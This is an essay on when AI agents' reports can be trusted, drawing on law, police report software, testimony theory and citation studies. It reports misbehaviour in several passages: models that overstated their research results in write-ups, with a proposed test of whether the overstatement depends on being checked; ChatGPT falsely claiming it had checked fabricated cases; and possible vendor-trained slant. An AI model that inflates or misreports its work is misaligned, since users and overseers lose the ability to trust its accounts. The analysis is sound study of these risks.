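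Agents fit this pattern when an organisation uses one to speak about its own business, as Air Canada found out in 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but according to a page it linked to, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. When Moffatt asked for the money, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

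In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia found it remarkable that the airline would imply its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

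The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company can also be negligent with a badly printed sign or a faulty thermometer. So the case shows that a company can have to pay for a chatbot's mistake, but it doesn't settle whether the company asserted anything through the chatbot.

The tenant is in a weaker position than Moffatt. If an agent on the landlord's own website had reported that dogs were allowed, she could have treated the report as the landlord's. But she used a general-purpose agent, whose maker has no view about the flat and never undertook to tell her about it. Developers also commonly warn users to check important answers. So perhaps nobody asserted that dogs were allowed, though the maker may still be responsible for how well its product works.

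### Agents' accounts of their own work

It matters more that no one answers for a report when an agent is reporting on its own actions, because the user often has no separate source to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could do AI research. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. They ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but both overstated their results in their write-ups.

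If a human researcher did this, we would want to know whether she had misread her results or misled her readers. Misleading them requires insincerity, which means asserting something one doesn't believe. An overstated write-up alone can't show insincerity, because the model might have lost track of a failed experiment when it condensed its notes, or copied the confident tone of published papers, most of which describe methods that worked. Either would be a malfunction, much like turning "considered" into "allowed".

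Calling a report insincere is useful if it predicts something that calling it a malfunction doesn't. A person hiding a bad result tends to hide it only from readers who can't check. Testers could give a model the same results and vary only whether it is told that someone will rerun the experiments. They could also ask it privately for the size of the improvement. If the model gives the right figure when told of a rerun and an inflated one otherwise, calling it a faulty instrument would omit the fact the user most needs, that its errors depend on whether it has been told of a check. If it overstates by about the same amount each time, a user can correct for that as she would for a clock that runs fast.

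A machine can also mislead people without being insincere. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. The cars worked as designed, and people at the company deceived the regulators. Similarly, if developers reward a model for write-ups that impress its graders, they may produce an agent that overstates its results. They needn't have intended this, so it would be closer to carelessness than to fraud, but the training is still the place to look for an explanation. Bell's method, which is to imagine a human colleague but leave out any question of sincerity, would not lead a user to ask about the training.

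### Photographs and machine output in court

American courts have long had to decide who answers for a picture, and they let lawyers introduce photographs in two ways. In the older one, a witness who saw the scene testifies that the photograph shows it fairly and accurately. The photograph illustrates her testimony, and the other side can cross-examine her. In the second, the photograph is called a "silent witness". There may be no one who saw what it shows, as with a camera in an empty bank at night, so the party offering it has to show that the process that produced it is reliable. The fridge log would have to be admitted the second way, because nobody watched the thermometer.

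Another question is whether sentences from machines are hearsay. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement that someone made outside court and a party offers as proof of what it states. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), prosecutors charged a man with illegally re-entering the United States. He said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. One of the agents had recorded the position with a GPS device, and the prosecution showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital pin and coordinates north of the border. The appeal court treated the image itself like a photograph, which contains no assertion. It held that the pin was not hearsay either, because Google Earth had placed it automatically from the coordinates and the hearsay rule covers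 only statements by people. A pin that a person had placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. The court added that a party who doubts such a program can challenge its reliability.

By this reasoning, "in range all night" isn't hearsay either, since no person wrote it. But a fixed rule determined the pin's position from the coordinates, while an agent given the same log can write different sentences.

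The legal scholar Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that the law pays too little attention to such differences. Courts worry about hearsay because an absent speaker may have lied, spoken unclearly, misperceived or forgotten. Roth pointed out that a machine's output can also be false by design, ambiguous or the result of faulty analysis, and that jurors can't detect these problems by looking at the output. Cross-examination and oaths are little use against a machine, so she proposed other safeguards, such as giving the opposing side access to the software before trial and disclosing the machine's earlier outputs.

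### A proposed rule for AI evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which recommends changes to the rules of the US federal courts, has drafted a new Rule 707 with such safeguards. The rule would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and that output would count as expert testimony if a person had given it. The judge would apply the tests for human experts, including whether the output rests on sufficient data and a reliable method. The party would ordinarily have to bring an expert who can explain the system.

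The draft borrows from the law on both instruments and witnesses. In exceptional cases, a party could replace the expert with convincing tests showing a low error rate, as one might when defending a thermometer's reading. But the committee also suggests that opponents might show that the system had given contradictory outputs, as they would when attacking the credibility of an absent speaker. It accepts that the lack of cross-examination remains a concern, and advises judges to consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes.

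No such rule is in force. The committee published a first version in August 2025, and many commentators thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not send it forward, because it would first have to publish the new version for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule could not take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

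Even if Rule 707 took effect, it might not cover the nurse's report. Suppose a patient sues over spoiled vaccines, and the nurse testifies that her agent told her the fridge had stayed in range. If a colleague had told her this, the other side could object that it was hearsay. Rule 707 would apply to the agent's statement only if the statement required expertise, and comparing 144 numbers with a limit of 8 hardly requires any.

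The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin wants to close this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT said the defendant was guilty. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could still admit some such statements, because the hearsay rules already have ways to separate what they should admit from what they shouldn't.

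The committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the hearsay rules have long had exceptions for statements by people who have died, who can't be cross-examined either. Bellin's proposal has the advantage of covering simple factual reports, which make up most of what agents tell people. It doesn't require courts to decide that an agent is a speaker in the philosopher's sense, only that its statements carry similar risks.

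The committee is also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes because courts have rarely had to deal with them. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents reported having dealt with deepfakes. Rini's suggestion that photographs now depend on the honesty of whoever presents them has therefore had little effect so far on how American courts treat photographs.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

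A police report can combine a recording, a machine's account of it and a person's signature. In April 2024, Axon, formerly Taser, launched Draft One, a program that drafts reports from the audio of body-worn cameras. An officer uploads the audio, edits the draft and signs the final version.

As with medical scribes, errors can enter both when software transcribes the sound and when a language model writes the narrative. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, warns that the language model's errors may compound the transcription errors.

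An AI-drafted police report from Heber City, Utah, became famous in January 2026 for describing an officer turning into a frog. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a sergeant's explanation that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The recording was accurate, but the software wrongly treated the film's soundtrack as part of the police call.

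In a trial in Lafayette, Indiana, Axon's form-filling tool, Form One, got names and number plates wrong even when they were clearly stated in the footage, according to police emails obtained by Forbes. One officer complained that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the product.

People noticed these errors because they were absurd or easy to check. A subtler one could arise in an example from Criminal Legal News, in which an officer shouts "the suspect has a gun!" The recording proves only that the officer shouted this, but a draft could state that the suspect had a gun, and a program that works only from sound has no picture to check that against.

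If the officer did see a gun, his signature turns the second version into his own testimony, and a court can question him about it. But if he saw a dark object, shouted in alarm, and later signed without noticing the change, he vouched for something he didn't see. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that officers who testify months or years later usually rely on their reports for the details. By then he may sincerely remember a gun, and a lawyer who cross-examines him will be testing a memory that the draft helped to form.

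The signature is therefore only as reliable as the review behind it. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, in which 92 experienced police supervisors assessed 80 reports without knowing that 20 of them had been drafted with Draft One. They rated those 20 as less accurate, by enough to move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. But when asked to identify the AI-drafted reports, they did no better than chance. Counting errors against the recordings would give stronger evidence than ratings do, but the result suggests that supervisors who review reports for approval won't reliably pick out the ones that need a second look.

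Careful review also takes time, and departments buy these programs to save time. The Heber City sergeant said AI saved him six to eight hours a week, but the ACLU of Oregon cites an earlier study by Adams and colleagues that found no time savings from Draft One. If checking a draft properly takes as long as writing a report, a busy officer has a reason to skim it.

An officer might also vouch for a report without knowing that it is slanted. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that companies could train their systems to hide the use of their own products or to make those products look good. A company that sells both stun guns and report-writing software would have a motive to do so. The warning is about incentives and doesn't depend on any company having done this. If one did, the company would be insincere, and the officer would pass on the slant in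 good faith.

Tracing any of these errors requires comparing the AI's draft with the officer's final report. EFF, a digital rights group, found that Draft One kept no record of which words came from the AI and which from the officer. According to Policing Insight, some police chiefs did not know which reports the program had drafted, because officers had pasted its text into reports they presented as their own.

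According to Kiowa County Press, Utah was the first state to require police to disclose that AI had helped to write a report. California followed with SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026. The California law requires a disclosure on every page and a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Departments must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. A defence lawyer who obtains the footage, the draft and the signed report can compare the footage with the draft to find the AI's errors, and the draft with the signed report to see what the officer corrected.

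California's law also requires the officer to sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true, and an AI draft doesn't count as an officer's statement. This matches the assurance view, on which nobody has told the court anything until a person takes responsibility for it. The law covers programs that work from an officer's dictation as well as those that work from camera recordings. With dictation, the officer has already said what happened and the program is a mediator that may have changed his words, but a program that works from a recording may be the first to describe the events.

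Wyoming, by contrast, has no law that requires either disclosure or keeping the first draft, according to SmarterArticles, though several police departments there are testing such programs. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any police narrative produced with AI, in a memo that EFF quotes. They may have been too strict about events the officer saw, since he can check the narrative against his memory. If the camera recorded something he didn't see, he would have to review the recording before he could honestly sign.

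## When a user is entitled to rely on a report

A police officer who signs an AI draft takes on a duty to check it. The nurse and the tenant have no such duty, and checking every report would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so they need to know when they may believe a report unchecked. The same question arises for human speakers. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's view that no kind of reasoning is more common, more useful "and even necessary to human life" than relying on what others report. Hardly anyone disputes that people learn this way, but philosophers have long disagreed about what makes it reasonable.

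### Default trust in speakers

Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on what other people have told her. Trust in testimony then reduces to perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives the words, remembers whether similar statements turned out to be true, and draws a conclusion. Elizabeth Fricker defends a local version, in which the reasons must concern the particular speaker and occasion, not people in general. Reductionists worry about gullibility, because without their requirement someone could be justified in believing an anonymous blogger just because she knew nothing against him.

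Non-reductionists such as Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid compared testimony with perception. People trust their eyes without testing them first, and Reid thought people are also disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. This view fits the case of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She knows almost nothing about him, yet it seems reasonable for her to believe him.

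It handles one of Lackey's examples less well. Some aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which seems to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but she has no idea how aliens use notebooks, so it would be irrational for her to believe it.

On hybrid views, the hearer needs only enough reason to make her trust not irrational, but the speaker must also be reliable. The tenant had enough reason to trust the agent, on such a view, because it had got twenty other listings right. But the agent was unreliable about hedged pet policies, so her belief that the landlord allowed dogs was not justified, though nobody could blame her for it.

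### Whether the default covers agents

Reid's reasons for default trust concern human nature, so they don't carry over to a program. Developers may train an agent to report accurately, but testing is needed to find out whether they have succeeded. An unfamiliar agent therefore resembles the alien notebook in that its English is fluent but the user doesn't know what connects its sentences to the facts.

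Burge's version is more promising because he applied it to computers himself. On his view, as *A Priori Testimony Revisited* describes it, a hearer is entitled by default to rely on her own understanding of the words and on the rationality of their source. Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* explains how he extended this idea to the four colour theorem, which implies that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that relied on a computer to check 1,834 cases. Burge compared their program to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a step this morning may use it without first testing her memory. Appel and Haken understood the program's steps and could have carried them out themselves, so they could rely on its output in the same way unless they learned of a malfunction.

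Duede and Davey accept this but argue that it doesn't cover neural networks, because nobody can say what procedure a trained network follows. They compare such a network to Burge's example of a genius whose explanations nobody understands. A good track record would give other people a reason to believe the genius, but without one they would not be entitled to. If a transparent program checks the network's proof, people are entitled to rely on the proof, because they understand what the program does.

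Their argument is about mathematics, but the same contrast applies to the fridge. Suppose the agent runs a ten-line program that counts the readings above 8 °C, and the clinic's technician has read the program. The technician can rely on the count much as Appel and Haken relied on their program's output. If the language model instead reads the 144 lines itself and writes "in range all night", the technician is in the same position as the genius's audience.

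A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel can't inspect his reasoning either, but she knows from her own life how people learn where a hotel is and why they might lie about it. Few users have a comparable sense of how an agent could read "considered" and report "allowed".

Default trust also works only if reasons for doubt tend to reach the hearer. A colleague who saw only half the log might hesitate or mention it. When an agent receives half the log, the notice that the log is incomplete goes to the model, and the nurse may see only the final text. She then has no reason to doubt the report, but that is because of how the system displays its output and isn't evidence that the report is sound.

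The usual objections to reductionism are much weaker when applied to an agent's reports. One is that, if reductionism were true, young children could never learn from their parents, because they haven't lived long enough to have reasons for trusting them. This doesn't apply to adults who start to use an agent. Coady objected that nobody has time to verify more than a little of what people say, and that checking one speaker by asking another is circular. But the page or log behind an agent's report usually still exists, and testers can compare thousands of reports with their sources. So it is reasonable to ask for positive reasons before trusting an agent, even for someone who would not ask for them before trusting a stranger.

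Those reasons are harder to find than one might expect. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews how people usually decide whether to believe something they read online. Style is normally some guide, because people who learn to write like physicists tend to learn some physics, but language models can produce the style without the knowledge. Checking plausibility can expose absurd claims, but it gives little support to likely ones, since a chatbot may state a guess in the same tone as a fact.

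Another method is to test a source on what the user already knows and then trust it on the rest. Magnus tried this with ChatGPT. It could answer well about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science but badly about a closely related thesis named after James, Rudner and Douglas. One of its answers gave the three names as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

That was a 2023 version of ChatGPT answering from its training, and an agent with the document in its context has an advantage over it. But the tenant's twenty listings raise the same problem. They are good evidence about deposits but almost none about conditional pet policies if no listing had one.

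*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) starts from two qualities of a trustworthy human testifier, competence and responsiveness to what the audience needs. It examines what would play the same roles in an AI system, without assuming that the system has beliefs or intentions. An agent that reported only "€300 deposit for dogs" would be competent but not responsive to the user's needs. Simple scores miss such omissions, but a track record should count them as failures.

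### What a track record shows

Even a long record of true reports can be worthless. Suppose the fridge leaves its range on 5 per cent of nights. Agent A reports "in range" on 98 per cent of the good nights and, wrongly, on 20 per cent of the bad ones. Agent B reports "in range" every night, whatever the log contains. Over 1,000 nights, we would expect these results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
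| "In range" on the 950 good nights | 931 | 950 |
| "In range" on the 50 bad nights | 10 | 50 |
| Correct reports | 971 (97.1%) | 950 (95%) |
| Chance of a bad night, given "in range" | 1.1% | 5% |

The last row comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For agent A,

P(bad | "in range") = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.010 / 0.941 ≈ 0.011.

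After A's report, the chance that the night was bad is about a fifth of what it was before, whereas B's report leaves it at 5 per cent, which the nurse could have known without an agent. Yet the two agents' accuracy differs by only 2.1 percentage points, because most nights are good and a score that counts all nights equally mostly measures how often an agent reports "in range" when nothing has happened.

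With a better fridge, the ranking reverses. If only 1 per cent of nights are bad, B is right 99 per cent of the time and A only 97.8 per cent, because A still raises false alarms on 2 per cent of the good nights. B is more accurate whenever fewer than about 2.4 per cent of nights are bad. A clinic that chose its agent by overall accuracy would then buy B, even though B ignores the log.

Experience won't quickly correct the mistake. If 5 per cent of nights are bad, about one month in five has no bad nights. In such a month B makes no errors, while A has a 45 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. A nurse comparing them over that month might well prefer B.

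The nurse could tell A and B apart in a few minutes by testing them on three old logs that she knows contain warm readings. B will miss all three. If A's misses are independent, it has a 0.8 per cent chance of missing all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). She would learn more from these logs than from a month of ordinary use, because accuracy on ordinary nights doesn't show that a report depends on its source. The local reductionist demands reasons that apply to this occasion, which here means that the nurse needs to know how the agent does on nights when the answer should be "no".

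### Asking a second agent

Instead of testing her agent, the nurse could ask another one. Suppose it has the same error rates as A, and both report "in range". The chance of a bad night falls from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent if the two agents make their mistakes independently, but stays at 1.1 per cent if they make exactly the same mistakes. It is still about 1.0 per cent if they agree on all the good nights and the second agent misses nine of every ten bad nights that A misses.

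Two agents may fail in the same way because they received the same truncated file or run on the same model under different brand names. Models from different companies may also share tendencies, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Marchal and colleagues warn that overlapping data and similar training goals could lead agents to gather and weigh evidence in the same ways, so that what looks like wide agreement is closer to repetition.

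Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than consulting one chatbot once. He mentions a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether some court cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not search. The cases did not exist, and a judge fined two lawyers who had cited them. This is an example of Coady's circle, since the lawyer relied on ChatGPT to check its own claims.

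Magnus doesn't measure how often different models make the same errors, and his conclusion is probably too strong for very different models. The clinic could measure this by giving both agents 100 old logs with warm readings. If each agent misses the warm readings in 20 logs and their errors are independent, about 4 of those logs should be the same. If 18 or 19 are the same, the second agent isn't worth its cost. A program that counts readings, or an alarm on the fridge door, may add more even if it is cruder, because it is likely to fail on different nights.

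### Whether "agent report" is a recognised kind

Few people will run such tests before they believe a sentence, and few test photographs either. Cohen and Meskin explain that viewers believe photographs because they recognise them as a type that carries information. Dan Cavedon-Taylor objected that this makes the value of photographs depend partly on viewers' attitudes. Cohen and Meskin reply in *Photography and Its Epistemic Values* by imagining someone who wants to learn about a dog called Fido and can ask one informant one question. Some informants are obvious truth-tellers, others are obvious charlatans, and the rest are ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous ones know about Fido and report honestly, but nobody can tell which.

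The sensible choice is an informant who obviously tells the truth. An ambiguous informant's answer might be just as good, but the person asking would have no reason to rely on it. So an informative source is more valuable if people can recognise that it is informative.

Users can easily tell that a report comes from an agent, but not whether it carries the information they want, since A and B produce the same words on most nights. By Cohen and Meskin's standard, agents are ambiguous informants, and "agent report" is too broad a type for users to believe a report just because it is one.

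Narrower types of report might do better, such as a count from a known program or an exact quotation with a line number. Users could come to treat these as birdwatchers treat the illustrations in a field guide. That would be reasonable only if the format comes from the process that made it reliable. If a model can write something that looks like an exact quotation in the same way it writes everything else, as the news assistants did when they reworded a union leader's statement inside quotation marks, readers will recognise the format and trust it for no good reason.

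### Recordings as a backstop

Default trust between people depends on more than human nature. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that much of it rests on norms that people can enforce. Anyone who testifies implies that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about, and a person who often gets things wrong acquires a reputation as a liar or an idiot. Recordings help enforce these norms, which is why Rini calls them a backstop.

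They do this partly by correcting particular statements. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. Rini thinks it matters more that people who know a camera may have been running have a reason to be careful and honest, even if they aren't so by temperament. She fears deepfakes will weaken both effects, since anyone embarrassed by a recording can call it fake. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, is less alarmed, arguing that social norms already support trust in recordings and that photographic manipulation has a long history.

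For agent reports, a saved copy of the file the agent received (the capture) could serve as the tape. If the clinic keeps it, anyone who doubts "in range all night" can open it and find the three warm readings. But a capture may be incomplete. Rini mentions a theory that the first shot at President Kennedy came before Abraham Zapruder started filming, and that investigators went wrong by assuming his film covered the whole shooting. If the agent received only the first half of the log and the warm readings were in the second, the capture will seem to confirm its report, and the nurse will need the original log to discover the mistake.

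The motive to report carefully is harder to reproduce in an agent, because an agent has no reputation to protect. Its developer does, and can use the mismatches people find to train or correct the next version. This could make future reports more reliable, but it gives the agent no motive to take care over the current report. It also works only if people find the mismatches and pass them on.

Marchal and colleagues suggest that agents could become a backstop, for instance by flagging errors in what politicians say. They also want agents to provide an audit trail on request, covering the evidence for a conclusion, the tools used and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. Such a trail would make a report easier to challenge. But if the model composes the trail, it is one more agent report, unlike Nixon's tape, which was useful because he didn't write it. Marchal and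 colleagues note that models' accounts of their reasoning can be plausible explanations for an answer already settled.

### How people treat AI reports

References help users catch errors only if users check them, and the available evidence suggests that few do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to put questions to nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers gave no instructions about the references and recorded the students' mouse activity. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on references at rates below 25 per cent. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poorer references.

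Twelve students are too few for precise figures, the systems date from mid-2025, and people can read a reference without interacting with it. Still, the students' task was to judge accuracy, so they had more reason to check than someone who just wants an answer. Ouyang and Narechania suggest that the students relied mainly on whether an answer sounded plausible, which would not have caught the error in the tenant's report.

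Checking does help those who do it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier work by Kim and colleagues, in which people who verified the sources got better at telling when they could rely on an AI system's answer, though they still relied on it too much. (Whether merely displaying sources raises trust is a question about design.)

But occasional checks by one person catch very little. Agent A wrongly reports "in range" on about 10 nights in 1,000, so a nurse who opened the log on one night in ten, chosen at random, would catch about one error in nearly three years. If 1,000 clinics did the same and shared their results, they would catch about 1,000 errors in that time, enough for a developer to see what the nights with errors have in common. Random checks are therefore more useful for building a shared record than for protecting the person who makes them.

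Whether people trust an AI system more or less than an equally accurate person is a separate question. *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, by Yuan, Allott and Kissine, describes an experiment to test this. Participants judge whether short general-knowledge statements are true and rate their confidence. They then choose between two conflicting answers, one labelled as an AI's and the other as a human's. Some participants are told that the AI is more accurate, some that the human is, and some are told nothing about accuracy. If people care only about reliability, the labels should make no difference when accuracy is the same. If the labels still matter, people are either avoiding algorithms or deferring to them for reasons other than accuracy. Yuan, Allott and Kissine have published results from a preliminary round with 100 people, which they used to choose the statements, but not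 yet from the main experiment with 180.

Blind people who ask an agent to describe a picture face a harder version of the nurse's problem, because they can't check the description by looking. Marchal and colleagues list guiding visually impaired people among the uses in which a wrong report can cause physical harm. A blind user who wants to know whether a bottle contains the right medicine could photograph it again from another side, then photograph a different bottle and see whether the description changes. This source-swapping test doesn't require sight. She could also feel the shape of the bottle, ask a pharmacist, or try a second app, though the app would help less if it ran on the same model.

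These checks take time, and a rule that nobody may believe an agent without making them would burden blind users most. The hybrid view is fairer to them because a user needs only modest reasons of her own, such as the results of a few tests on bottles she already knows. Whether she is entitled to rely on the report then depends mostly on whether the agent is in fact reliable for that kind of picture.

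## Design features that change the warrant

Developers can give users better reasons to rely on a report without improving the model that writes it. Cabitza and Colombo argue in *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) that the warrant for a machine's output comes from the whole practice in which people use the machine, not from the machine alone. A telescope contributes to knowledge because astronomers control how they use it and can contest the results, even though it doesn't perceive as they do.

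Some design features tie part of a report to its source so that the model can't change that part, which makes it more like a photograph. Others help people challenge a report and find out where it went wrong, which makes it more like testimony from someone who will be held accountable for it.

### Quotations that software checks

An ordinary program can check a quotation by searching for the same words in the capture. Expectations about pet policies don't affect the search, so "dogs allowed" will fail the check if the page reads "dogs considered case by case".

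In a stricter design, the model points to a passage and software copies the words out of the document, so the model never writes the quotation itself. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a service that works this way. The service guarantees that each pointer leads to a real place in the documents supplied, which it usually divides into sentences for this purpose. Anthropic notes that it can't yet cite images, so it couldn't quote a chart of the fridge's temperatures. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with an earlier version of the idea, called Deterministic Quoting.

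In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested how well models quote without such help. They gave three tools the same 102 papers that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Each tool filled in a table with one row per paper, including a quotation and its page number, and a script searched the papers for the quotations. All 100 quotations from OpenAI's Codex and all 101 from Claude Code matched the papers word for word. Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 quotations, and only 42 of the other 94 were on the page it gave.

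The tools also had to judge whether each paper discussed the plume in substance or only mentioned it in passing. Codex wrongly classed 79 per cent of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, and Claude Code 40 per cent. So a tool can quote a paper perfectly and still misjudge whether the paper discusses a topic in substance.

A quotation can also mislead when it is separated from its context in the source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three research systems, each made up of several agents that search the web and write a long report together. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of the extracts from single documents had lost context they needed. When the same part of the system summarised several documents at once, 62 per cent of the sampled sentences had an unsupported claim or a problem with citations.

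In the rental example, a checked quotation would have exposed the mistake. The report would have read: "Dogs allowed with a €300 deposit. The page reads: 'dogs considered case by case, deposit €300'." The first sentence is still wrong, but the tenant can see the evidence against it without opening the page. If the agent had quoted only "deposit €300", the quotation would have passed the check, but the tenant would not have learned that dogs are considered case by case. Developers should therefore require a quotation for each claim rather than one per report.

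### Figures that software extracts

Whether the fridge stayed in range depends on all 144 readings in the log, so the agent can't settle it by quoting one line. But a short program can find the highest reading, compare it with 8 °C, and put both the figure and the verdict in the report. That part of the report then depends on the log, and the model's expectations about medical fridges can't override it.

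Suppose that this program misses 1 per cent of bad nights, perhaps because part of the log sometimes fails to arrive, while agent A missed 20 per cent. The other figures stay the same, so 5 per cent of nights are bad and the system reports "in range" on 98 per cent of the good ones. The chance that a night was bad, given an "in range" report, is then

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.0005 / 0.9315 ≈ 0.05 per cent.

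With agent A it was 1.1 per cent. The nurse would receive a false "in range" report about once in 2,000 nights instead of once in 100.

Most of this gain disappears if the model can still change the result. Suppose the program passes its figure to a model, which writes the final sentence and reports 2 per cent of the breaches it receives as "in range". The system then misses about 3 per cent of bad nights, and the chance of a bad night after an "in range" report triples to 0.16 per cent. It is safer for the program to write the figure directly into the report.

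### Links to the passage

A link makes a report more like testimony from a speaker who names her source. The reader still relies on the speaker for the claim, but can follow it up. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chain from the claim to the citation, to the evidence in the source, and to the reader's check. The chain can break because the cited page doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

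Recent research agents mostly fail in the second way. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested cited reports written by 14 models, using an AI judge to compare the claims with the cited pages. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, reduced the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

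These percentages may be somewhat too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, although it may have been meant only for the last. The companies have also released stronger models since. Other studies give very different figures. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), 37.4 per cent of 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers fully supported the claim and 46.7 per cent supported part of it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study that found insufficient support for only about 11 per cent of 98,020 claims.

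The studies differ in the systems they tested and what they counted. A page that states a landlord's deposit but not the pet policy would only partly support the tenant's report, so a strict judge would fail the report. Hirsch and colleagues also counted sentences that needed a citation and had none. The three systems had adequate citations for 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 per cent of the sentences that needed them. The system with the smallest model scored lowest, and it often attached invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them.

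Some improvements take little work. The agent that wrote AI-Q's final reports worked from other agents' notes. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with extracts from the cited pages, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent on a larger set of questions. Telling the agent not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Both gains are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of three to four points.

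Links can also disappear when an agent revises its own report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68 per cent of the reports that one agent, Sonar DR, produced after reflecting on its draft had no citations. Even a good link shows the page as it is now, so if the landlord rewrites the pet policy tomorrow, the tenant will see the new wording and will need the capture to see what the agent received.

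### Originals kept with the summary

A screenshot or a file of raw readings lets the user examine the evidence herself. It is the most photograph-like part of a report, but including it doesn't make the agent's sentences any more like photographs. The law of evidence has a model for combining such records with statements.

U.S. federal courts normally require the original document to prove its contents. Rule 1006, in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, makes an exception for records too bulky to examine conveniently in court. A judge may admit a summary, chart or calculation instead, but the party offering it must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place. The judge can order that party to bring them to court.

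An amendment in force since December 2024 separates Rule 1006 summaries from illustrative aids, which only help a jury understand other evidence. A Rule 1006 summary is itself evidence, whether or not anyone has introduced the originals. In a 2023 report to the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, the rule's drafters complained that some judges had confused summaries with illustrative aids.

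If the nurse reads "three readings above 8 °C, around 03:20" in her agent's report and then checks that part of the log, she is using the report as an illustrative aid, and a mistake in it may do little harm. If she relies on "in range all night" without opening the log, she is using the report as a Rule 1006 summary. By the rule's standard, the log should then be available to anyone the report affects, including the doctor who gives the vaccines.

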